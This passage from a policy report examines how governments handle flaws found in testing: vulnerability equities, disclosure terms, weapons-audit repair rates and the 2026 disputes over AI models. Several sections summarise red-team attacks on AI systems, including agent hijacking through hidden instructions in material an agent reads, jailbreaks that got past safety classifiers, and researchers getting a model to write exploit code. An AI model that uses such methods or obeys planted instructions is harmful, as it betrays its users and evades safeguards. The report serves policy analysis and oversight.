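- For intelligence and policing, they ask how useful the flaw is, and whether some other method would do the same job.
- For industry, they ask what would happen to the government's relations with companies if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
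- For foreign relations, they ask the same about other governments.

The default is to disclose a flaw unless an agency can show an "overriding interest" in using it. But the charter doesn't assign weights to the questions, so two boards could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same flaw.

The exceptions matter more to anyone arranging a test. An agreement with an outside partner, or a sensitive operation, can keep a flaw out of the normal process. The agency then keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only the number of such flaws. The details are in a classified annex. A 2016 case under the earlier rules suggests how an agreement can have this effect. The FBI paid an outside party to open the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers, then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the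 technical details.

A flaw also stays out of the process if it is already "publicly known", which under the charter includes any flaw the vendor knows about. Testers can therefore keep a flaw out of the process by telling the vendor on the same day as the sponsor. But because fixes already existed for the flaws Mojave found in Puerto Rico's voting system, the VEP did not require ODNI to tell the vendor that the system still had those flaws.

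### What the public learns about retained flaws

The secretariat must write a yearly report with at least an unclassified summary, and the charter lets the government give the report to Congress. In December 2019, Congress required annual reports to Congress. Intelligence officials must now supply unclassified totals of the flaws disclosed under the process and of those known to have been fixed.

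The first such figure became public in February 2025, when the journalist Kim Zetter reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of them had been through the process in earlier years, so agencies had probably kept those ten for a time. The figure doesn't show how many flaws agencies were still keeping, because 39 could be nearly all of the flaws they reviewed that year (if they reviewed 40) or about a tenth (if they reviewed 400).

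The percentage of flaws an agency discloses can also mislead. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws in products made or used in the United States that had gone through its internal review. But the rest could include the most dangerous flaws, and the agency could have used some of the 91% before disclosing them.

The charter's published text seems not to have changed since 2017, although it put the Cybersecurity Coordinator in charge and the White House abolished that post in May 2018. In November 2018, Britain's GCHQ published a similar process, which also favours disclosure and leaves the decision inside government.

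### The chance that somebody else finds the flaw

Keeping a flaw is safer if nobody else is likely to find it, and two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often others do. Ablon and Bogart, in the RAND Corporation's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, examined more than 200 attack programs held by a private group. Other people found and published about 5.7% of the underlying flaws per year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, used records of flaws reported to software makers and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

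These rates differ partly because reported flaws are probably easier to find than those a skilled group keeps for itself. The difference adds up over time. At a constant yearly rate *r*, the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Over five years, that is about 25% at the RAND rate and 56% at a rate of 15%.

Both studies predate AI models that can search software for flaws, so the true rate is probably higher now. At 50% a year, there would be an even chance that someone else had found a flaw the board decided to keep by the time of its first annual review. It would be sensible to revise the charter to require a review every three months, at least for widely used software.

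### Terms for people who report flaws

Civilian agencies follow a much stricter rule for flaws that outsiders report to them. In September 2020 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which required each of these agencies to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy and to bring all its internet-facing systems into scope within two years. Agencies must accept anonymous reports and can't restrict testing to vetted people or American citizens. They may ask a reporter to wait for a reasonable, limited time before disclosing the flaw to others, but may not otherwise restrict disclosure.

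The directive also forbids agencies to submit the reported flaws to the VEP "or any similar process". Without that ban, a volunteer who reported a hole in a benefits website might be giving a spy agency a way into a foreign ministry that runs the same software. Some good hackers would then stop reporting. The ban doesn't stop an intelligence agency from keeping the same flaw if it finds it by itself, and the directive doesn't cover defense or intelligence systems. It also doesn't address red teams that agencies hire, whose rights depend on their contracts.

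The Defense Department's disclosure policy bars researchers from publicly disclosing any details of a flaw without the department's explicit written permission, and it sets no date after which they may publish anyway. In return, the department promises to use the reports for defensive purposes, to repair its own networks and applications or those of its vendors. This promise is valuable, but researchers have no way to check that the department keeps it, and they may not be free to warn other users if the department is slow to act.

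Commercial bounty platforms vary more. HackerOne's general guidelines have favoured publication once the owner has closed a report, and have allowed a researcher to publish as a last resort if 180 days pass without a disclosure timetable from the owner. A customer's own terms can override these guidelines. Bugcrowd has treated reports as confidential unless the customer agrees to publication. On any platform, researchers in invitation-only bounties usually have to keep their findings secret.

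| Rules | Can the reporter tell the public? | Limits on government use |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 20-01 | Yes, after a reasonable wait if the agency asks for one | Agencies may not send the flaw to the VEP |
| Defense Department programme | Only with written permission | Promise of defensive use |
| HackerOne's general guidelines | Usually, unless the customer's terms forbid it | None in the guidelines |
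| Private bounties | Usually only with the customer's consent | Depends on the contract |

The usual argument for the stricter terms is that a company that pays for a report expects to control it. That control is fair while the company is repairing the flaw, but afterward it mostly protects the company from embarrassment. A hacker who wants to stay free to speak may have to refuse the terms, as three researchers did with Swiss Post's. A government sponsor could use the platform's payment system but replace its confidentiality clause with the wording from Directive 20-01.

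### The clearinghouse for software flaws

AI tools are likely to find flaws faster than vendors can repair them. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also set up the classified tests of AI models, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The clearinghouse is meant to keep participants from duplicating each other's scanning, find and verify flaws, and coordinate repairs and the distribution of patches.

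The order does not list the clearinghouse's members, but AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The Treasury must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA when it forms the clearinghouse, so the NSA has a say in the design. The order does not give the NSA a right to see every flaw, but it doesn't bar the agency from seeing them. It does not name ordinary software vendors as participants, though they would have to write most of the patches.

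The order doesn't require anyone to tell a vendor about a flaw. Suppose an AI developer's model finds a flaw in the software that hospitals use to schedule operations, and the developer reports it to the clearinghouse. The vendor can't write a patch until somebody tells it about the flaw, and the order's emphasis on repair makes it likely that somebody will. But the order sets no deadline for telling the vendor, and doesn't specify what happens if an intelligence agency asks for a delay.

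Ropes & Gray, an American law firm, wrote in June that the operating rules were still to come, and none appear to be public yet. The firm advised companies to consider how the scheme fits with existing disclosure frameworks and warned that courts might subpoena the data. For now, a developer can avoid the problem by notifying the vendor before it notifies the clearinghouse, which the order does not forbid.

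The government's own AI tests could create the same difficulty. If the NSA measures a model's hacking ability by letting it search real software, the model may find previously unknown flaws in products from companies not involved in the test. The VEP should apply to those flaws, but a confidentiality agreement with the model's developer could conceivably bring them under the exception for partners. A sponsor should therefore state in the testing agreement that confidentiality covers the model but not any flaws it finds in other people's products.

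### The December 2026 dispute over cryptography

The most serious findings of 2026 came from the developers' own tests. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working separately on unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said these posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

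The government had given its own warning three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office as saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. Neither announcement identified the affected methods, which may slow attackers but also makes it harder for a bank to decide which systems to replace first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns that people who lack solid information may rush the upgrade and cause expensive failures.

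Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in production. One would expect this difference from careful disclosure, since publishing an attack is much riskier when people rely on the method it breaks.

The dispute is mainly about whether the companies should keep looking for flaws. The New York Times reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said Google had paused too. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and to get a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would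 be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reports a request for a pause but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause, and it describes testing models' cryptographic abilities in the present tense. The companies might have stopped looking for new attacks while still measuring what each model can do. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) writes that the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it wasn't slowing AI. A request to stop one kind of research might not count as slowing AI, so the denial may not rule out such a request.

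Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, made the best-known case against slowing discovery. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and accepts that disclosure may have to wait while people prepare defences, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic method because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical result will stay within one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that business.

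The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work, and it couldn't steal attacks they hadn't yet developed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's right to decide how companies conduct this sensitive research. Whether a pause helps depends on how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. Two American companies separately found weaknesses within months, which suggests that it might not take long, although they may not have found the same ones.

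A pause could also let Chinese laboratories catch up. One of Reuters' sources said the pause at Anthropic had lasted nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this research, provided that Chinese laboratories are doing the same work. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts think controls would harm national security. On the evidence so far, Goldwasser's position is the stronger one, but only if the laboratories can keep their unpublished attacks from being stolen.

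Giving the NSA a "first look" at findings would be harder to defend than delaying publication. The agency protects American systems and breaks foreign ones, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the staff and skill to attack the best models in tests. It is therefore the agency best qualified to receive the findings, but also the one with the most use for an unrepaired weakness. If it sees findings first, the rule should require that NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, receive them within a few days.

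### Whether agencies have kept test findings

There is no public evidence that an American agency has taken a flaw from a bug bounty, a disclosure programme, a voting machine review or an AI evaluation and kept it for spying or attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because any such decision would almost certainly be classified, and the published VEP totals don't separate flaws found in tests from flaws that agencies found for themselves.

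Officials also withhold reports to protect users, to avoid embarrassment or because a developer insists on it, so secrecy about a finding is not evidence that the state is keeping the flaw for its own use. In the cryptography case, the NSA publicly urged people to replace the older methods, which would be odd if it hoped to exploit a weakness in them for years. But replacement is slow, and the agency could exploit a weakness in the meantime. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weakness.

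Congress could reduce this uncertainty without exposing any flaw. It could require the yearly VEP report to include how many flaws came from government-sponsored tests, how many of those the board restricted, and how long vendors waited to hear about the rest.

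## Getting findings acted on

A vendor may leave a flaw unfixed for years even if it hears about it on the first day. A finding can lead to change in three main ways. The system owner can choose to repair the flaw. An authority can order a remedy, as California's secretary of state did by withdrawing approval of voting machines. Or political leaders can decide for themselves how much a finding matters, as Pentagon leaders did when they kept SERVE out of the 2004 election.

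Testers have to convince different people depending on how they try to get a finding acted on. Engineers want a flaw they can reproduce, and a regulator also needs legal grounds to act. A president can act on much less, so a disputed finding may lead to a product's removal from the market within a day while a solid one gets no response.

### Repairs and retests

Suppose two agencies each test their systems and try to fix what they find:

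| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 200 | 50 |
| Flaws repaired | 40 | 45 |
| Repairs that passed a retest | 30 | 44 |
| Known flaws still open | 170 | 6 |

A press release about flaws found would make Agency A look four times as successful as Agency B, but only 15% of Agency A's known flaws have been fixed, compared with 88% of Agency B's. Similarly, the Pentagon's total of 33,086 actionable reports from volunteers doesn't by itself show how many flaws were fixed.

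Retesting matters because a repair may block only the method that the testers used. For example, a developer might train a model to refuse a dangerous question in English, but the model might still answer it in Marathi. An owner can also mark a flaw as closed by formally accepting the risk, which is sometimes sensible but does not fix the flaw.

How much testing improves security depends partly on how quickly flaws are repaired. Ten flaws left open for a year each give attackers 3,650 flaw-days in which to exploit them, compared with 700 for 100 flaws left open for a week each. A sponsor who wants to know whether testing made a system safer should ask how many serious flaws were found, repaired and retested, and how long each stayed open.

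### Weapons with known flaws

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at what happened after tests of American weapons. It drew on security test reports from 2012 to 2017 for selected weapons, most of them still in development. It also interviewed the military's test organisations, the NSA and the offices in charge of nine major weapons programmes, chosen to cover each service and several kinds of weapon.

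Testers often took control of systems with simple tools. A two-person team got into one system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team displayed a message on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Operators often failed to notice an attack. When one team forced a system to restart, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

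Earlier assessments had already identified some of these flaws. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and it used the same flaws to take control of the system. Programme officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but for some reason had not put it in place, and they blamed contractor error. In a different test, the team exploited ten previously identified flaws.

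The figure of one repair in 20 comes from a single test report that GAO used as an example, so it is not the Pentagon's general repair rate. GAO chose the nine programmes by judgement and warned that readers could not generalise from them. It also withheld the weapons' names for security reasons, so outsiders can't check whether the programme ever repaired the other 19 flaws. But the example is strong evidence that authority over a system is not enough to get it repaired, because the Defense Department owned the weapon, had a written list of its flaws and could give orders to the programme office.

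Programme officials who doubted the results often complained that testers got more information and access than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the NSA replied that an enemy doesn't work under a tester's limits on time and money. Most tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with a system. One weapon relied on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack, and security concerns kept another team from attacking through classified networks. Test teams also looked for the easiest way in, so a programme that fixed all 20 flaws on its list would probably still have had others.

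GAO's next report on the subject, in March 2021, suggests one reason why repairs stall. Three of the five programmes it examined had no cybersecurity requirements in their contracts when the department awarded them. A contractor without such requirements can charge for each repair as extra work, and the programme office has to find the money.

### The inspector general's follow-up

In March 2020 the Defense Department's inspector general published an audit of how units had responded to red team findings. The auditors rechecked flaws from a 2012 audit and examined newer ones from military exercises, operational tests and assessments of individual agencies. They found that units did not consistently fix the flaws or list unfixed ones in a formal plan with deadlines.

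In June 2026, more than six years later, DoD OIG, the inspector general's office, still listed four of the audit's recommendations as open. One told the head of US Southern Command, which is responsible for operations in Latin America, to rank its unrepaired flaws by risk, act immediately on the most dangerous and put any that had to wait into an approved plan. The other three asked the Secretary of Defense to assign an organisation to work out how many red teams the department needs and what training and tools those teams should have.

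The open recommendation means that after six years the inspector general had not accepted that Southern Command had done what the audit asked. It doesn't prove that the original flaws are still there, since the command may have replaced the computers, or repaired them without giving the auditors the paperwork they required.

Broader figures suggest that the backlog was growing at the time. DoD OIG counted 530 cybersecurity recommendations in its 2019 summary, of which the department had closed 200 (38%) and left 330 open. In its 2020 summary it counted 656, of which the department had closed 197 (30%) and left 459 open, some of them from 2011. If the 656 included the 330 still open in 2019, auditors had added 326 recommendations and the backlog had grown by 129. These recommendations come from all kinds of audits, not just red teams, and one may cover a single password or a whole department's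 training, so the percentages are only a rough guide to how quickly the department repairs flaws.

Civilian agencies have had firmer deadlines. Binding Operational Directive 19-02, which CISA issued in 2019, gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. CISA scanned those systems itself, so it could check whether a flaw remained. Automatic scans mostly detect known types of flaw and can't repeat a red team's more inventive attacks, but a sponsor can apply the same principle by having the testers, not the system's owner, decide when a flaw is fixed.

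### Voluntary repairs at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers have voluntarily fixed some flaws much faster than the Pentagon's weapons programmes have. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the released version. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the two flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that takes over the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws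 within one business day of CAISI's report.

UK AISI worked with the company for longer on safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers attacked again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI says it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which it sorted by importance. Some led it to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to retrain the filters. OpenAI does not say that it fixed every flaw, but it reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards had become much stronger and that, by the end, an attacker developing a general way around them would have set off many warnings.

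Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes attacks on its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check a model's conversations for harmful content. Government testers got past early versions with hidden instructions and disguised requests. Anthropic patched the weaknesses that the hidden instructions exploited. It redesigned the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, which was probably more useful than a quick patch because it dealt with a whole class of flaws. It was still using another jailbreak to improve its defences at the time of publication. Anthropic gives no repair times, so readers cannot compare its speed with OpenAI's.

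These accounts are believable, but almost everything in them comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to the developers' posts for details. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the same posts. Both governments endorsed these accounts without publishing their own tests to confirm the repairs.

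The kind of flaw also helps explain the speed of the repairs. Customers were already using ChatGPT Agent, an attack on it would have embarrassed OpenAI, and the company could update the product centrally without outside approval. A weapons programme may have to pay a contractor and retest an aircraft before it can change any software. The 2025 repairs are therefore good evidence that developers will act on a finding when doing so is easy and in their interest, but much weaker evidence that they would act on one that required them to cancel a launch.

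### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of organisations for defensive work. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

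The finding that officials acted on came from a company, Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without detailing the threat.

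At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models down for everyone, and customers lost Fable at about 10 p.m. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick had called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction. When Amodei called back to say the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

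The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws that were already known. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions the exploit code and reports that all eight of the other models the company tested could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, thought the government's response was disproportionate and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

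An administration official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. This argument has some merit, because if one method gets a powerful model to do something harmless, a similar method might get it to do something that weaker models can't. But the thousands of hours of testing before launch were evidence against that, and officials have not published any test showing that Amazon's method unlocked such an ability.

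David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, defended the order, saying that the administration acted reluctantly after Amodei refused its request and denying any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). His account may be true, since Anthropic did decline to withdraw the model, but without published reasons for the order, other motives cannot be ruled out.

The order rested on unusual legal grounds. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, its export bureau had concluded that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Export law also has no standard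 for how numerous or how serious jailbreaks must be to justify taking a model off the market.

### How much CAISI's findings counted

CAISI had tested the models before the order, but no known CAISI finding prompted it. According to Politico's reporting, cited by Transformer, the officials in the first discussions included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Chris Fall, who heads CAISI, held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline.

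The best evidence that CAISI's judgement counted comes from the next two weeks. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the company's changes inadequate, and that Anthropic then made more. Agency heads gradually approved the result. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

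Anthropic, by contrast, says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true if CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted one gap closed. But the official had an interest in showing that experts supported the restrictions, and Anthropic in showing that its product had been safe all along. CAISI could have settled the matter with a one-paragraph statement, but officials had told it to stop publishing.

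On this evidence, CAISI had little influence on the decision to restrict the models but probably had some on the terms for their return. The evidence for its influence on the terms comes from only one unnamed official, who gave the NSA equal credit. Transformer's view that CAISI was peripheral fits the decision to restrict the models better than the negotiations over their return. By then, Anthropic could not sell its model until the agencies were satisfied, so it had to take their testers' objections seriously.

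Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. If eight other models could give the same help, the classifier did little to hinder criminals and made programming somewhat less convenient, so it may have satisfied officials without making anyone much safer. Anthropic measured both the 99% figure and the other models' abilities itself, and independent retests would show whether the change was worthwhile.

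### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI avoided a government order by agreeing to limit the release of its new model. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that the administration would approve customers case by case and that the request followed concerns from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office.

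*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cites an Axios report that the White House cleared the full launch of OpenAI's model after technical testing and talks with the company's executives. OpenAI set the release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The company objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

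Nobody has published what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to both the delay and the approval. The government may have found a flaw that OpenAI fixed, or found nothing and let the launch go ahead. It may also have spent the 13 days working out who had the authority to decide. OpenAI agreed to the delay two weeks after officials had taken a competitor's best models off the market, so its consent is weak evidence that developers would accept such a delay without a threat.

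### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Act sets out when the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may test general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and what it may do with the results. The Act's strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether a developer is obeying the Act, if the documents the Office has requested are not enough. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the EU, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In either case, the Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

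The Commission may appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through the developer's software interface or by other technical means, including the source code. In its demand, the Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and name the possible fines. Anthropic received no comparable explanation in June 2026.

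Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer comply with its duties under the Act, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". A developer that refuses a request can be fined under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the developer, and if the developer offers to make changes, the Commission can make that offer binding.

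Developers' duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not evaluate them, issue orders or impose fines until 2 August 2026. Models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, no completed Article 92 evaluation or Article 93 order appears to be public. The Commission had held these powers for only four months, so this isn't evidence that it is unwilling to use them. Developers may also have avoided orders by making changes during private talks, which outsiders would not see.

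The Act gives testers a legal way to get problems fixed, but it does not make them fully independent. The AI Office belongs to the Commission, which also promotes European AI and negotiates trade with Washington, so the Office could have political reasons to leave an American model alone or to single one out. The independent experts partly protect against this, because their findings would be awkward to ignore. The Act's powers also mainly cover models offered in Europe, so a developer can respond to a difficult demand by keeping its next model out of the European market.

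### Cooperation or authority?

The case for voluntary testing rests largely on access. A regulator can demand model access and documents, but it would struggle to compel engineers to explain every week where their system is weakest. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so testers could keep working. Anthropic gave government testers details of how its safeguards were built and the safeguards' live scores, and was in daily contact during critical phases.

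Developers might share less if a finding could get their product shut down. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies joining the new American scheme may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and red team results. Anthropic and OpenAI both briefed the government before launch in 2026, and in each case officials then delayed the launch or withdrew the product. Another developer could reasonably decide to disclose as little as possible.

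After the restrictions, Anthropic promised designated government testers earlier access to its most capable models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for their tests. It also promised to notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks. Anthropic made these promises just after losing its best products for almost three weeks, and the offer of computing power could make the testers depend on the company they are testing. Still, the promises suggest that a threat does not necessarily end cooperation.

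Transformer argues that testers need authority, and that CAISI has little influence over outcomes because nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to it. Still, OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix two problems that CAISI found. A tester without power seems able to get repairs that are cheap and suit the developer. There is no public case of a developer cancelling or long delaying a launch solely because CAISI or UK AISI advised it to, though such a decision could easily have stayed private.

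The weapons audits also weaken the case for authority. The Pentagon could order its own programmes to repair flaws, yet at least one programme left 19 of 20 unrepaired. Legal power helps only if someone checks the repairs and has a reason to use the power. The June restrictions show the opposite danger, since officials used extensive powers in response to a disputed finding without publishing their reasons. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI and federal leadership in testing the most advanced models. Both companies would benefit from a predictable process, but their proposals may still be right.

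A sponsor can keep most of the engineers' cooperation with the testers by giving someone else the power to order a remedy. The system's owner would have to answer each serious finding in writing by a fixed date, either with a repair the testers can check or with reasons for refusing. Disputes would go to a named official who can restrict the system, must publish reasons and can be challenged in court. Engineers could still talk frankly to the testers, although they would know that a serious flaw might eventually reach that official.

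The American order has no such procedure. As the Brennan Center points out, nobody knows what will happen if the 30 days run out while the testers are still working or still disagree with the developer. The government and the developers should agree on a procedure before a dispute over a particular model arises, because once it does, each side will know which rule would favour it.

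## Judging a published government evaluation: the DeepSeek case

Most readers must decide how much of a government evaluation to believe from a press release, a minister's comment and perhaps a long technical report, without seeing the testing agreement or the report's draft. CAISI's comparison of American AI models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a good case to practise on, because people have called it both a confirmation of old warnings and a political hit piece.

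### Questions from state auditing

State auditors examine the government that pays them, so they have thought about independence for longer than AI testers have. In 2007 their international organisation, INTOSAI, adopted the Mexico Declaration, which it now numbers INTOSAI-P 10. The declaration's eight principles reduce to seven questions, since two of them concern reporting:

- Does the office have a legal status that the government can't easily change?
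- Is its head safe from dismissal over an unwelcome finding?
- Can it choose what to examine?
- Can it get all the information it needs?
- Does it decide what its reports contain and when they appear?
- Does anyone check what happened after its recommendations?
- Does it have enough money and staff, and control over them?

The questions about law, leadership and resources apply to a technical tester without changes, but those about choice and information need some adjusting. An auditor usually has a legal right to any public body's records, while an AI tester can freely examine a model only if its developer lets everyone download it. Comparing two models also requires equal access to both, which matters little to an auditor examining one ministry.

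The question about reports needs an exception for working attacks, which a tester may have good reason to withhold. The question about follow-up needs the most change, because a foreign developer doesn't have to answer an American agency's recommendations. The nearest equivalent is to repeat the same tests on the developer's next model.

The declaration doesn't ask whether the auditor's measurements are right. A tester under a minister's thumb can still measure accurately, and a fully independent one can use a bad test. So a reader needs some further questions, and it is better to ask them first, before forming a view of the sponsor's motives:

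1. Write down each claim, who made it and the number behind it.
2. Check whether the testers treated the models alike.
3. Find out which tests an outsider could repeat.
4. Compare the claims, including the officials' statements, with the numbers.
5. Look for comparable findings about the sponsor's own side.
6. Then ask the seven questions about the testing body.

### What CAISI tested

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study advanced Chinese models and publish evaluations of them. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a press release of 30 September 2025, presents the evaluation as a response to that instruction. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance.

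The public benchmarks included SWE-bench Verified for software repair, GPQA for science and several mathematics contests, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. No standard test existed for political content, so CAISI wrote its own. It contained 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security trade site.

| Subject | Main result | American side of the comparison |
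|---|---|---|
| Software and hacking | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | The best of the four models |
| Cost | 35% lower than V3.1 for similar performance | GPT-5-mini |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions | GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 answered 94% of harmful requests, against 8% | "U.S. reference models" |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Communist Party narratives | "U.S. reference models" |

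In the hijacking test, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads during a task, such as an email. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In the jailbreaking test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using one common jailbreak.

"Over 20% more tasks" could mean 60% against 50%, which is a fifth more, or 70% against 50%, which is 20 percentage points more. A ratio such as "12 times" is also hard to interpret without the two rates behind it, which the press release does not give. An agent that follows 60% of planted instructions is dangerous, while one that follows 0.6% might be tolerable for some jobs, yet either could be 12 times worse than a rival.

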